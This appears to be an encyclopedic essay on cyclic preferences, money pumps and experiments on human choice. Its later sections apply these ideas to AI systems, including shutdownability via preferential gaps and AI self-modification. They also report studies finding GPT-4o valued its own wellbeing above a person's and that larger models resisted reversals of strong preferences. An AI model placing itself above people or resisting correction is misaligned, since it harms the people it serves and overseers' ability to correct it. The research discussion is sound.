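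Two settings that feel the same might still belong to different categories. Raffman suggests that two colour patches may look different in kind when we judge them separately but the same when we judge them together, and Andreou finds this plausible. The coffee drinker might likewise call A bland and B sweet on separate mornings, yet taste no difference between them side by side. If so, Andreou's principle would exclude the plan for A. But if she considers all three cups good coffee, the principle excludes no plan, and her sugar intake could still be decisive or irrelevant.

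MacIntosh argues that someone with truly cyclic preferences should go all the way to setting 1000, because he prefers every step. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the man also has attitudes to the series as a whole, and would never pick 1000 if he could choose directly from all the settings. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that advancing may always satisfy the man's preferences best, but denies that he ought always to advance, because an act that best satisfies his preferences can still fail another condition for being what he ought to do.

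### Is there a best setting?

Defenders of transitivity deny that a rational person would prefer every step. If the values of the steps add up to the value of the whole journey, and the journey is a loss, then at least one step must be a loss.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy tried to show how the man could detect such a step. In their example, as Tenenbaum and Raffman report it, he describes each setting many times during a trial period. He might call the lower of two neighbouring settings moderately rather than slightly painful in 3.7% of trials, and the higher one in 4%. He can't feel the difference on any one occasion, but these figures are evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more. He should therefore count that extra pain against the money, and at some point the money will no longer be worth the pain.

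Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now, which the figures don't change. They also describe a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If her preferences are stable and each cigarette gives her the same pleasure, she faces the same trade-off every time. Orthodox theory then seems to allow her to smoke always or never, but not to smoke a few cigarettes and quit, even though that looks sensible.

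Elson argues that the puzzle is a version of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet if we remove enough grains, the heap is gone. Most philosophers conclude that the principle about single grains is false at some point, although that point may be unknowable or indeterminate. Elson says the same of the principle that one more step is always worth $10,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman had set the comparison aside because the man is weighing pain against money rather than looking for the last bearable pain. Elson replies that this weighing can also be vague.

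To illustrate, he gives the money at setting n a value of 5n and the pain a disvalue of about 1.333 to the power n. The step from 9 to 10 adds 5 in money and about 4.4 in pain, so it is worth taking. The step from 10 to 11 adds 5 in money but about 5.9 in pain, so it isn't. The man does best at 10, and from 16 onwards he is worse off than at 0. If the man's values are like this but vague, he has a range of best settings with no clear boundary, and his preferences don't form a cycle.

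This would make money an ordinary consideration with a weight of its own at every setting, as in the weighting that ranked the cups B, C, A. It doesn't explain away the coffee drinker's cycle as easily, because nothing in her case is vague. She can taste a difference of two lumps but not of one. Arntzenius and McCarthy's argument is a stronger challenge to her preferences, since she might describe B as sweet slightly more often than A. But she can answer that she wants coffee that tastes sweeter to her, and that a difference in her descriptions over many mornings isn't a difference she can taste.

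Budolfson, who is sympathetic to the orthodox reply, describes a case in which the puzzle remains even if a best setting exists. A technician starts the man at that setting, tells him so, and offers him $10,000 to go up one step. The extra pain would leave him worse off overall, but only by an amount that seems insignificant, while the money is clearly significant. Many people would find it reasonable to accept. If the technician repeated the offer every week and the man accepted each time for the same reason, he would end up at 1000.

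## What do people do when their choices are inconsistent?

In the 1950s and early 1960s, several experimenters looked for stable cycles in people's choices and found none that chance couldn't explain. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, suggested that they had lacked a theory to predict where cycles would occur. He started from a rule like the coffee drinker's, worked out which options should produce a cycle in someone who followed it, and offered people those options.

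### Tversky's gambles

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble came on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. People could therefore easily see the difference in prize between neighbouring gambles, but not the difference in chance. Tversky expected some people to pick the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart. These choices form the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a, in which the prize is the weak preference term, like sugar intake in the coffee case.

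People often choose differently when they face the same pair twice, so one round of cyclic choices proves little. Tversky counted someone as preferring x to y if he chose x more than half the time. Writing P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y, he then tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

If P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½.

Tversky selected eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates because their choices in a preliminary session leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers hard to remember. They played one of their chosen gambles for real money at the end of a session. Six of the eight violated the condition, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c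 over d 80%, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%.

Because Tversky selected his participants, his experiment can show that reliable cycles occur but not how common they are. Cycles also depend on how far apart the options are. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were further apart.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen of 36 students passed the preliminary session, and in the main session their choices among three applicants formed cycles about 31% of the time, compared with the 20% expected under weak stochastic transitivity. None of the fifteen had noticed the cycles. When one student was shown his own cycle, he said he must have made a mistake, but when he heard the rule that produces such cycles, he called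 it a reasonable way to choose.

### Cycles or changing rankings?

Suppose a coffee drinker ranks three cups A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although her preferences were never cyclic. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with days in place of voters. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who always picks the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building each day.

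They propose a test that allows for such changes. Any single ranking of three cups agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. However often a person switches between rankings, then, the three percentages can't add up to more than 200. In symbols:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

For a cycle of five options the limit is 400, and Tversky's first participant reached 410. Regenwetter and colleagues checked all limits of this kind together and calculated that sampling error alone would produce a misfit as large as this participant's about a third of the time. Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded at least one limit, but only one did so significantly. Iverson and Falmagne had already used the correct statistical distribution in 1985 and found that only one participant's violation was significant, even by Tversky's own criterion.

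Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They updated Tversky's prizes for inflation and added two more sets of gambles, one with equal average winnings and one with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in each set. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the limits significantly, both from the same student, which is about as many as one would expect by chance. The test had reasonable power, detecting about 77% of the 1,000 alternative patterns they simulated.

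Changing rankings could explain these choices, but the results don't establish that they do. A drinker with the stable cycle who picks the wrong cup a third of the time would also produce the two-thirds pattern. Regenwetter and colleagues find very high error rates unsatisfying as an explanation, but they grant that some mixture of cyclic preferences might fit the same data. They also criticise the practice of making people choose one option every time, though they followed it themselves. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles can't say so, and near-ties can easily produce cycles by accident.

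The dispute has continued. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report a review of six replications of Tversky's task in which many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in the predicted way. This is evidence that the violations were not pure chance, but a person whose ranking changes from one choice to the next can also violate the condition, even though each ranking is transitive.

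Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a different source of cycles. To see the idea, take three lotteries that each pay one of three equally likely prizes:

- X pays $2, $4 or $9.
- Y pays $1, $6 or $8.
- Z pays $3, $5 or $7.

If the lotteries are independent, X pays more than Y in five of the nine possible combinations, Y pays more than Z in five, and Z pays more than X in five. All three pay $5 on average, but someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will have cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference with lotteries of this sort, even after they considered transitive explanations that allow for random variation. So stable cycles seem rare in Tversky's task but more common with options designed to produce them in another way.

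### Has anyone been pumped?

Tversky's participants chose between gambles, but nobody offered them a series of trades around the cycle. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for experiments that had tried this. In 107 articles on money pumps and transitivity, they found no demonstration of a person being continually exploited through cyclic choices among three or more options. This is weak evidence that people resist money pumps, because experimenters may rarely have tried to exploit them this way.

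In ordinary life, people may also rarely make every comparison in a cycle. Tversky imagines a car buyer who adds one cheap accessory after another to a $2,089 car until it costs $2,593, at which point he might prefer the plain car. But people who have moved from x to y and then to z seldom go back to compare z with x, and x is often no longer for sale.

The nearest thing to a tested money pump uses preference reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) demonstrated these in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. One of their bets offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. Another offered an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Their expected values are almost the same, about $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

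A trader can exploit this inconsistency. Suppose a woman prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5, but would choose the safer one if offered both. The trader sells her the riskier bet for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $3. She now has no bet and is $2 poorer.

Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on reversals and related inconsistencies, but only four tested whether people lost money in this way. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu 1990), the number of reversals across several groups fell from 39 to 5 after at most two such trades. In a group with no limit on trading, it fell from 55 to 1 after three. Cherry and colleagues reported in 2003 that the reversal rate began at 33%, halved after three rounds and dropped below 5% after the ninth. In a 2007 experiment by Cherry and Shogren,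 reversals disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of 54 people. But Berg and colleagues found in 1985 that reversals stayed as frequent while costing 39% less on average.

People whose choices are inconsistent can lose money to a trader, but most soon stop. It is less clear whether the losses alone teach them to stop. Arkes and colleagues cite one experiment in which preference reversals became much rarer over five auctions although nobody exploited them, and another in which reversals persisted over six rounds with real money.

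A preference reversal may not involve a cycle. *Preference reversal* (1990) lists cyclic preference as only one of several rival explanations. People may use one mental procedure to set a price and another to choose. If so, a trader who profits from the mismatch between their prices and choices is exploiting the difference between the two procedures, and people who learn to avoid the loss may never have had cyclic preferences.

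### Which way of choosing do people follow?

Experiments on planning mostly use risky choices, in which people's later choices can differ from their plans. McClennen's gambler, for example, planned to gamble at the second stage of her game but preferred a guaranteed sum once she got there. Economists call her pattern of preferences the common ratio effect.

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) used real money to test four principles whose violation might explain the common ratio effect. They found violations of timing independence, which requires people to make the same choice whether they decide before a chance event or after it. A resolute person satisfies this principle because she does after the event what she would have committed to beforehand. The violations therefore suggest that not everyone is resolute, but they don't show whether those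 who aren't foresaw their later choices.

To tell naive, resolute and sophisticated people apart, one also has to know what they expected to choose. Suppose the gambler could buy a place in the two-stage game. If she were naive or resolute, she would expect to gamble at the second stage, so she would value the game as a 33% chance of $2,500. If she were sophisticated, she would expect to take the certain sum, so she would value it as a 34% chance of $2,400. Her later choice would then distinguish the first two types, because a resolute person would gamble and a naive one would take the certain sum.

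In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) recorded participants' evaluations and decisions in an experiment. They classed very few participants as sophisticated and most as naive or resolute, with naive slightly more common. If the same held for people with cyclic preferences, the Upfront Money Pump would work on very few of them, because it exploits sophisticated choosers. A trader would do better with the Standard Money Pump, which can exploit naive choosers.

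Later experimenters have changed the design. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, had people make two decisions with a random event in between, and added a myopic type. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, asked people to divide a sum of money without knowing the probabilities, and compared a session with monetary incentives to one without. They put people who follow expected utility theory in a separate category. These people's choices don't show whether they look ahead, follow a plan or decide afresh, since all three methods lead them to the same choices.

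People are harder to classify as myopic, sophisticated or resolute when probabilities are unknown, because they must also revise their beliefs as they learn more. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* rejects the hypothesis that people update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, for more than half of its participants. A person who seems to have abandoned her plan may instead have revised her beliefs in a way that doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

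None of these designs tests resolute choice with cyclic preferences. In the experiments on risk, the gambler has a favourite plan, and the experimenter can see whether she carries it out. These experiments don't show how people like the coffee drinker, who has no favourite, would settle on a plan.

### Why did she stop trading?

Suppose an experimenter puts a coffee drinker with a stable preference cycle through the Upfront pump, and she turns down C at the last offer. The experimenter can't tell why from her refusal alone. She may have come to prefer A, either for good or only until the trader leaves. She may still prefer C but be following a plan. Or she may have noticed that the trader makes money from her and decided to refuse whatever he offers.

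Two more choices would help. On another day, a different seller could let her pick between A and C, and the original trader could offer her C in exchange for A, with no other offers before or after.

| Why she refused C | Choice from a different seller | Single offer from the same trader |
|---|---|---|
| She now prefers A for good | A | Keeps A |
| She preferred A only during the pump | C | Takes C |
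| She was following a plan | C | Takes C |
| She distrusts the trader | C | Keeps A |

These choices would reveal a lasting change of preference or distrust of the trader, but they would not distinguish a temporary change from a plan. The experimenter could ask the drinker at the last offer which cup she would rather have. She would then have to tell a preference from a resolution, and McClennen himself explained the difference in different ways at different times. The distinction matters because a drinker who revises her preference to escape arguably concedes that the preference was at fault.

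The trading experiments on preference reversals raise the same problem. When a reversal disappears, the person may have lowered her price for the riskier bet, raised her price for the safer one or changed her choice between them. Even knowing which answer changed wouldn't show whether her preferences had changed, since she might quote a lower price to protect herself while valuing the bet as much as before. Similarly, people labelled "resolute" in the planning experiments may not have acted against a preference, because someone whose preferences had changed to fit her plan would make the same choices.

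The evidence that people revise their choices is clearer when no trader is involved. Tversky cites a 1965 study of business executives by MacCrimmon, which indicated that people tend to make their choices transitive when they see their own cycles. The executives faced no money pump, so a plan to avoid one can't explain the change, although they may have wanted to look consistent in front of the experimenter.

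### From behaviour to rationality

MacCrimmon's finding suggests that many people regard their cycles as mistakes. It doesn't prove that they are right, just as the fact that Tversky's student approved of his rule doesn't prove that the rule was good. What people accept on reflection is evidence about their standards, and those standards can conflict.

Tversky thought transitivity was one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, but he doubted that his participants were necessarily irrational. Comparing complicated options feature by feature saves effort and usually works well. People who do it assume that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods", whereas Tversky had designed his experiments to take advantage of them. This argument is a good defence of a shortcut, but it doesn't help the coffee drinker, because her cycle isn't a rough estimate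 of some other preference that she would find if she thought harder.

Arkes and colleagues go further and deny that coherence is a universal standard of rationality, partly because they find so little evidence that violating it leaves people worse off. Their evidence matters to anyone deciding whether to work on removing cycles from her preferences. It doesn't undermine Gustafsson's argument, which needs only one possible case. Rabinowicz wouldn't be refuted either if experimenters did manage to money-pump people with stable cyclic preferences, since he doubts only that the loss proves them irrational.

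## Could an AI system keep inconsistent preferences and still avoid exploitation?

People with inconsistent preferences rarely meet a trader who tries to exploit them. An AI system that buys, sells or negotiates for its owner might meet many, so its developers would have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Some writers therefore predict that capable AI systems will have consistent preferences, whether or not rationality requires consistency.

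In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes a money pump in which he pays a penny to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. He calls this a dominated strategy because he would have done strictly better by keeping the first slice.

Inconsistent exchange rates have the same effect. In another of his examples, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades all eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and an orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing.

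Yudkowsky argues that if an agent never wastes what it wants in these ways, we can describe it as giving everything a consistent value, even if it never calculates one. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But people might be unable to spot a powerful AI's remaining mistakes, so it would look consistent to them.

Turning this into a prediction requires the further assumption that something will push AI systems away from exploitable preferences. Developers want competent systems, customers drop systems that waste money, and AI systems may help to design their successors. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, these pressures should all work against such preferences.

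### Is it worth removing every cycle?

An AI system with inconsistent preferences loses money to a money pump only if a trader knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Even with consistent preferences, a system can lose money to people who lie to it, threaten it or know more about the stock market. Developers might prevent larger losses by teaching a system about markets than by searching its preferences for cycles.

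Company boards also face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycle as Condorcet's voters. Either these cycles rarely do much harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. The same could be true of an AI system whose decision method takes little computation but sometimes produces cycles.

Gustafsson's argument needs only one possible case, so these points don't affect it. They matter for predictions, which depend on how likely the cases are. Developers would have good reason to remove the cycles that traders are likely to find, and much less reason to remove the rest.

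It can also be hard to tell whether a system has been exploited. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares the victim of a money pump to a traveller who flies out and comes home. She is back where she started and has paid the airline, but she wanted the trip. A system that swaps A for C, C for B and B for A− might likewise want that sequence of cups. If preferences can be about whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so learning that a system is consistent doesn't tell us what it will do. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, also from AI Impacts, observes that the arguments apply only to agents whose choices can thwart their preferences. They apply to the coffee drinker because she cares about which cup she ends up with and how much she has paid.

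### Missing preferences and circular preferences

Writers on AI have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent risks choosing dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of the cited theorems proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four conditions, but their theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

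Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

A utility function can't represent such gaps. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?*, an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant an equal score, anchovy would score the same as both, so pepperoni would score the same as mushroom.

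People with gaps can lose money too. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against a preference, but she ends up with less than she had. Thornley suggests that an AI system could avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, which is close to the memory rule that left the coffee drinker stuck. For a system that has gaps but transitive preferences, and that knows the whole decision tree, Thornley proves that the policy never requires a choice against a preference:

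1. Suppose the system turned down W to reach a choice between X and Y. Since it can look ahead, it did this only because it doesn't prefer W to both of them.
2. Suppose the policy now forces it to act against a preference. The policy must exclude X, because the system prefers W to X, and leave only Y, although the system prefers X to Y.
3. By transitivity, the system then prefers W to Y as well.
4. It therefore prefers W to both X and Y, which contradicts step 1.

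The third step fails for cyclic preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker can take A or go on to a choice between B and C. She may go on, because she prefers C to A. But once she has turned down A, the policy excludes B, so she has to take C even though she prefers B. In the Upfront Money Pump, every plan that avoids the payment also goes against one of her preferences. So we can't infer from the safety of incomplete preferences that cyclic preferences are safe.

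Gustafsson objected in the comments on Thornley's post that the policy is a form of resolute choice. When the choice is between the album and the egg minus a dollar, the original egg is no longer available, so its owner has no reason to let it affect her choice. Thornley replied that an advanced AI could follow the policy even if it isn't rational. Separability might be true as a claim about rationality even though machines will not follow it.

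A defender of cyclic preferences can likewise reply that a machine that keeps A at the last offer of the Upfront pump doesn't pay, whether or not keeping A is rational. But Thornley can also say that a system with preferential gaps can follow the policy without ever passing up anything it prefers. A system with cyclic preferences does have to pass up something it prefers, so we need some further reason to expect it to keep to its plan.

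Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem that applies to cycles. Let p(X, Y) be the price an agent would pay to switch from X to Y, and suppose that no series of swaps that ends where it started has a positive total price. Then if p(X, Y) and p(Y, Z) are both positive, p(Z, X) must be negative, because otherwise the round trip from X to Y to Z and back to X would have a positive total price. The drinker would pay a cent for each swap from A to C, C to B and B to A, so her round trip costs three cents. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is far less than showing that an agent must maximise expected utility.

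Even for cycles, the theorem assumes that the price depends only on what the agent has and what the trader offers. A resolute agent's price also depends on its plan. It might pay a cent to swap B for A in a café but refuse the same swap as part of a money pump, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### How far the results for incomplete preferences reach

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) extends the results to preferences that are neither complete nor transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. Petersen counts an agent as invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss, whether or not its preferences force it to, and never passes up a sure gain. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent avoids any that another of them previously dominated. This rule only breaks ties, so the agent never has to choose against a preference. Petersen proves that sophisticated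 agents who follow the rule are invulnerable, as are naive agents in a somewhat narrower range of cases.

The rule builds on one in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule first eliminates every option that the agent likes less than another, then any remaining option that the agent ranks equal to an eliminated one. Bradley proves that this is certain to leave an option to choose only if the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference. Here, Bradley's rule eliminates all three cups, A, B and C.

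Even without cycles, an agent that follows a plan may behave in ways that reflect little of its original attitudes. Petersen wants to protect preferential gaps because Thornley has proposed using them to design AI systems that let people shut them down. Critics worry about what they call trammelling, in which an agent's policy gradually fills in the gaps as the agent turns down more options, until it behaves as if its preferences were complete.

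Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule has started walking, we can predict what it will reach, but it picked its direction arbitrarily. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this merely moves all the trammelling to the moment when the agent picks its plan. A weak preference can likewise lose its effect on what the agent does if the agent still holds it but its plan has already settled every choice.

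### What could hold a machine to a plan?

Suppose an AI system has the coffee drinker's preferences and needs to avoid A− in the Upfront pump. Its developers could train it on many series of offers and reward it for keeping its money. It might then learn to refuse C at the last offer while still taking C over A in a café. When nobody was trading with it, it could still use its weak preference for less sugar to choose between B and C.

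The outcome depends largely on what else the training rewards. If the system gets a higher reward for sweeter coffee, it will probably learn the plan that ends with C, and a preference for less sugar won't affect its choices in the money pump. A system that learns to choose C over B during trades might also start doing so in cafés, and its developers wouldn't easily notice the change.

Ordinary training methods may not produce cyclic preferences. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which gives each answer a score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such scores can represent preferences only if those preferences are transitive. If the majority preferences of the people who judge the answers form a cycle, as with Condorcet's voters, the scores must misrepresent at least one of those preferences.

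Other models can learn cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes tests on artificial data in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The models' accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as they learned to recognise the best answer, and then to 100% as they learned the cycle. A model that gave each answer a single score could order at most five of the six pairs correctly, or 83%. The smallest version of one of the models never learned the cycle.

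A system might change itself instead of relying on training. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an artificial general intelligence could have reason to modify its utility function to make credible promises, bargain better and resist blackmail. The change could influence others only if they could observe at least part of the function. In the Upfront pump, the system would only have to influence its own later choices.

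If the system blocked some of its future actions, it would keep the weak preference but be unable to act on it in the money pump, and someone could still charge it for the block. If it rewrote its preferences instead, which preference it gave up would depend on its plan. To make itself keep A, it could replace C ≻ A with A ≻ C, which would give up the preference based on taste but leave both preferences for less sugar intact. To make itself take C, it would have to reverse B ≻ C and so give up part of its concern for sugar.

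Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from the start and follows it whatever it later learns. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After heads, paying only loses money, but an updateless agent pays anyway. Petersen notes that people who work on AI alignment often discuss resolute choice under the name "updatelessness".

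In the money pump, the system learns nothing new, so ignoring new evidence makes no difference. It avoids exploitation because it compares whole policies and can exclude every policy that ends with A−. But its preferences among A, B and C are still cyclic, so it needs a rule for choosing one of them.

The system must also choose the same policy each time it reconsiders. Suppose it starts the Standard Money Pump with a policy that ends with B. At the last offer, it reconsiders and picks a policy that would have ended with C. An agent following this new policy from the start would never reach the last offer, but the policy still includes a choice there, which happens to be "accept". If the system accepts, it pays for A−. To prevent this, it has to remember its original policy or always break ties in the same way.

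An updateless system might be able to keep its cyclic preferences because it makes only one choice, and a single choice can't take it around the cycle. But if that choice covers every situation it will ever face, the system could keep its weak preference without ever acting on it, like a drinker who has decided to take three lumps of sugar everywhere.

### Would reflection remove a weak preference?

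Suppose an AI system cares mainly about its task and uses people's interests only to choose between plans that are about equally good for the task. Its concern for people is then a weak preference term, like the drinker's concern for her sugar intake, and can produce the same kind of cycle. We might expect the system to notice the cycle on reflection and drop its concern for people, since that matters less to it than the task.

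Consistency alone doesn't require this. Yudkowsky points out that any consistent ranking of the pizzas would stop the loss, and that his argument doesn't determine which one to adopt. The table lists the six strict rankings the coffee drinker could adopt.

| New ranking, best first | Preferences she reverses | Choices in which the cup with less sugar still wins |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C ≻ A | All three pairs |
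| B, C, A | A ≻ B | B over C |
| C, A, B | B ≻ C | A over B |
| C, B, A | A ≻ B and B ≻ C | None |
| B, A, C | A ≻ B and C ≻ A | B over C, A over C |
| A, C, B | B ≻ C and C ≻ A | A over B, A over C |

Only the ranking C, B, A removes every effect of the weak preference, and it requires her to reverse two preferences. If she reversed as few as possible, she would choose one of the first three rankings, each of which still favours less sugar in at least one pair. Even if she cared more about keeping C ≻ A than about keeping the other two, she could choose B, C, A, which satisfies her taste and still gives less sugar some influence.

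A system might also see a drawback in making a successor consistent. Suppose it gives the successor the ranking A, B, C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, although the original system prefers C to A. Any other way of making the preferences consistent would also lead the successor to pay for some swap that the original system considers a change for the worse. If the original system cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about, it has to weigh such swaps against the losses that the cycle might cause.

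Greater capability threatens weak concerns more than reflection does. A weak preference affects choices only when the options are nearly tied, and a system that measures its task more precisely will find fewer near-ties. If the coffee drinker learned to taste a difference of one lump, she would rank the cups C, B, A without deciding to care less about sugar. Similarly, an AI that spares people only when sparing them makes no noticeable difference to its task might spare them less often as it notices smaller differences.

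A small fixed weight is more robust, because it counts in every comparison and doesn't create a cycle. Miller and colleagues tell a story in which AI systems come to trust each other by each adopting a little of the others' concerns. At first only one of them cares about human welfare, but eventually almost all of them give it some weight. Bargaining could spread a weak concern for people in this way. But they also suggest that strong competition might lead such systems to converge on whatever utility function is best for influencing other agents, in which case concern for people would survive only if it helped in bargaining.

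Current language models provide some evidence about both kinds of concern. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred from GPT-4o's choices how it trades different people's lives and wellbeing against each other and against its own. Disturbingly, it placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But its choices often closely fitted logarithmic curves, on which each further life or other good adds value, though less than the one before. GPT-4o therefore seemed to trade off concern for people against other things, rather than use it only as a tie-breaker.

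Mazeika and colleagues also asked models how they would rate futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. This suggests that they would rather keep strong preferences but would be less resistant to changing weak ones, since reversing a slight preference is a mild change. The researchers only collected the models' answers and did not give the models a chance to revise their own preferences.

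### Cycles in language models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They made the models choose between pairs of events, presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. They then sampled sets of three events and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. If a model picked at random, a quarter of the sets would be cyclic, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

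This is good evidence that cycles are rare among arbitrary outcomes. But 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so even 1% would be more than 200,000 cycles, and a trader needs only one to exploit the system. Random sampling could easily miss cycles that depend on a weak preference, since they arise only when some of the options are nearly tied. Tversky found reliable cycles in people by using options designed to produce them.

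Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked more closely at repeated choices. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should sacrifice, and comparing the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each model saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

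Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ranking with random errors could explain the models' answers. If it could, a model that usually chose X over Y and Y over Z would choose X over Z at least as often as it made either of the other choices. The models violated this condition more than random error would explain, even with the wording and order fixed.

A model can violate the condition without having cyclic preferences. For example, it might choose X over Y and Y over Z 90% of the time, but X over Z only 60% of the time, so that it still usually prefers X to Z. Some violations were cycles, though. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

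Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may have several consistent rankings and use one of them on each occasion, like the coffee drinker who ranks her cups differently on different days. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. On the sacrifice task, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required the equivalent of almost five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that related errors across items could produce a similar pattern, and that they have no independent evidence that the models contain separate rankings.

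If the explanation is right, whether a trader can exploit a model depends on how long the model keeps the same ranking. Suppose a myopic model is equally likely to rank the options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B, always with A− just below A. If it picks one ranking and uses it throughout the Standard pump, it never pays, because it ends with A, B or C. If it picks a new ranking at every offer, it accepts each swap with probability ⅔, so it makes all three swaps and pays with probability (⅔)³, or about 30%. If each pair were offered separately, the model would choose each option with the same frequency in both cases.

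Neither experiment put a model through a series of trades, so neither can show whether a model judges each offer alone, looks ahead or follows a plan. Mazeika and colleagues did, however, offer GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. Its answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount rate falls with delay, and fitted a constant rate poorly. Like Strotz's consumer, a system that acted on such preferences could make a plan and later prefer to abandon it, even if its preferences contained no cycles.

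A direct test would take a model that reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A through the Upfront pump. An identical copy would get only the final offer, to swap A for C, with no history. If the copy took C and the original kept A, the earlier offers or a plan must have caused the difference, since both started with the same preferences. This comparison is better controlled than any available with people, but it wouldn't show whether the original was acting against its preference for C over A or had revised that preference.
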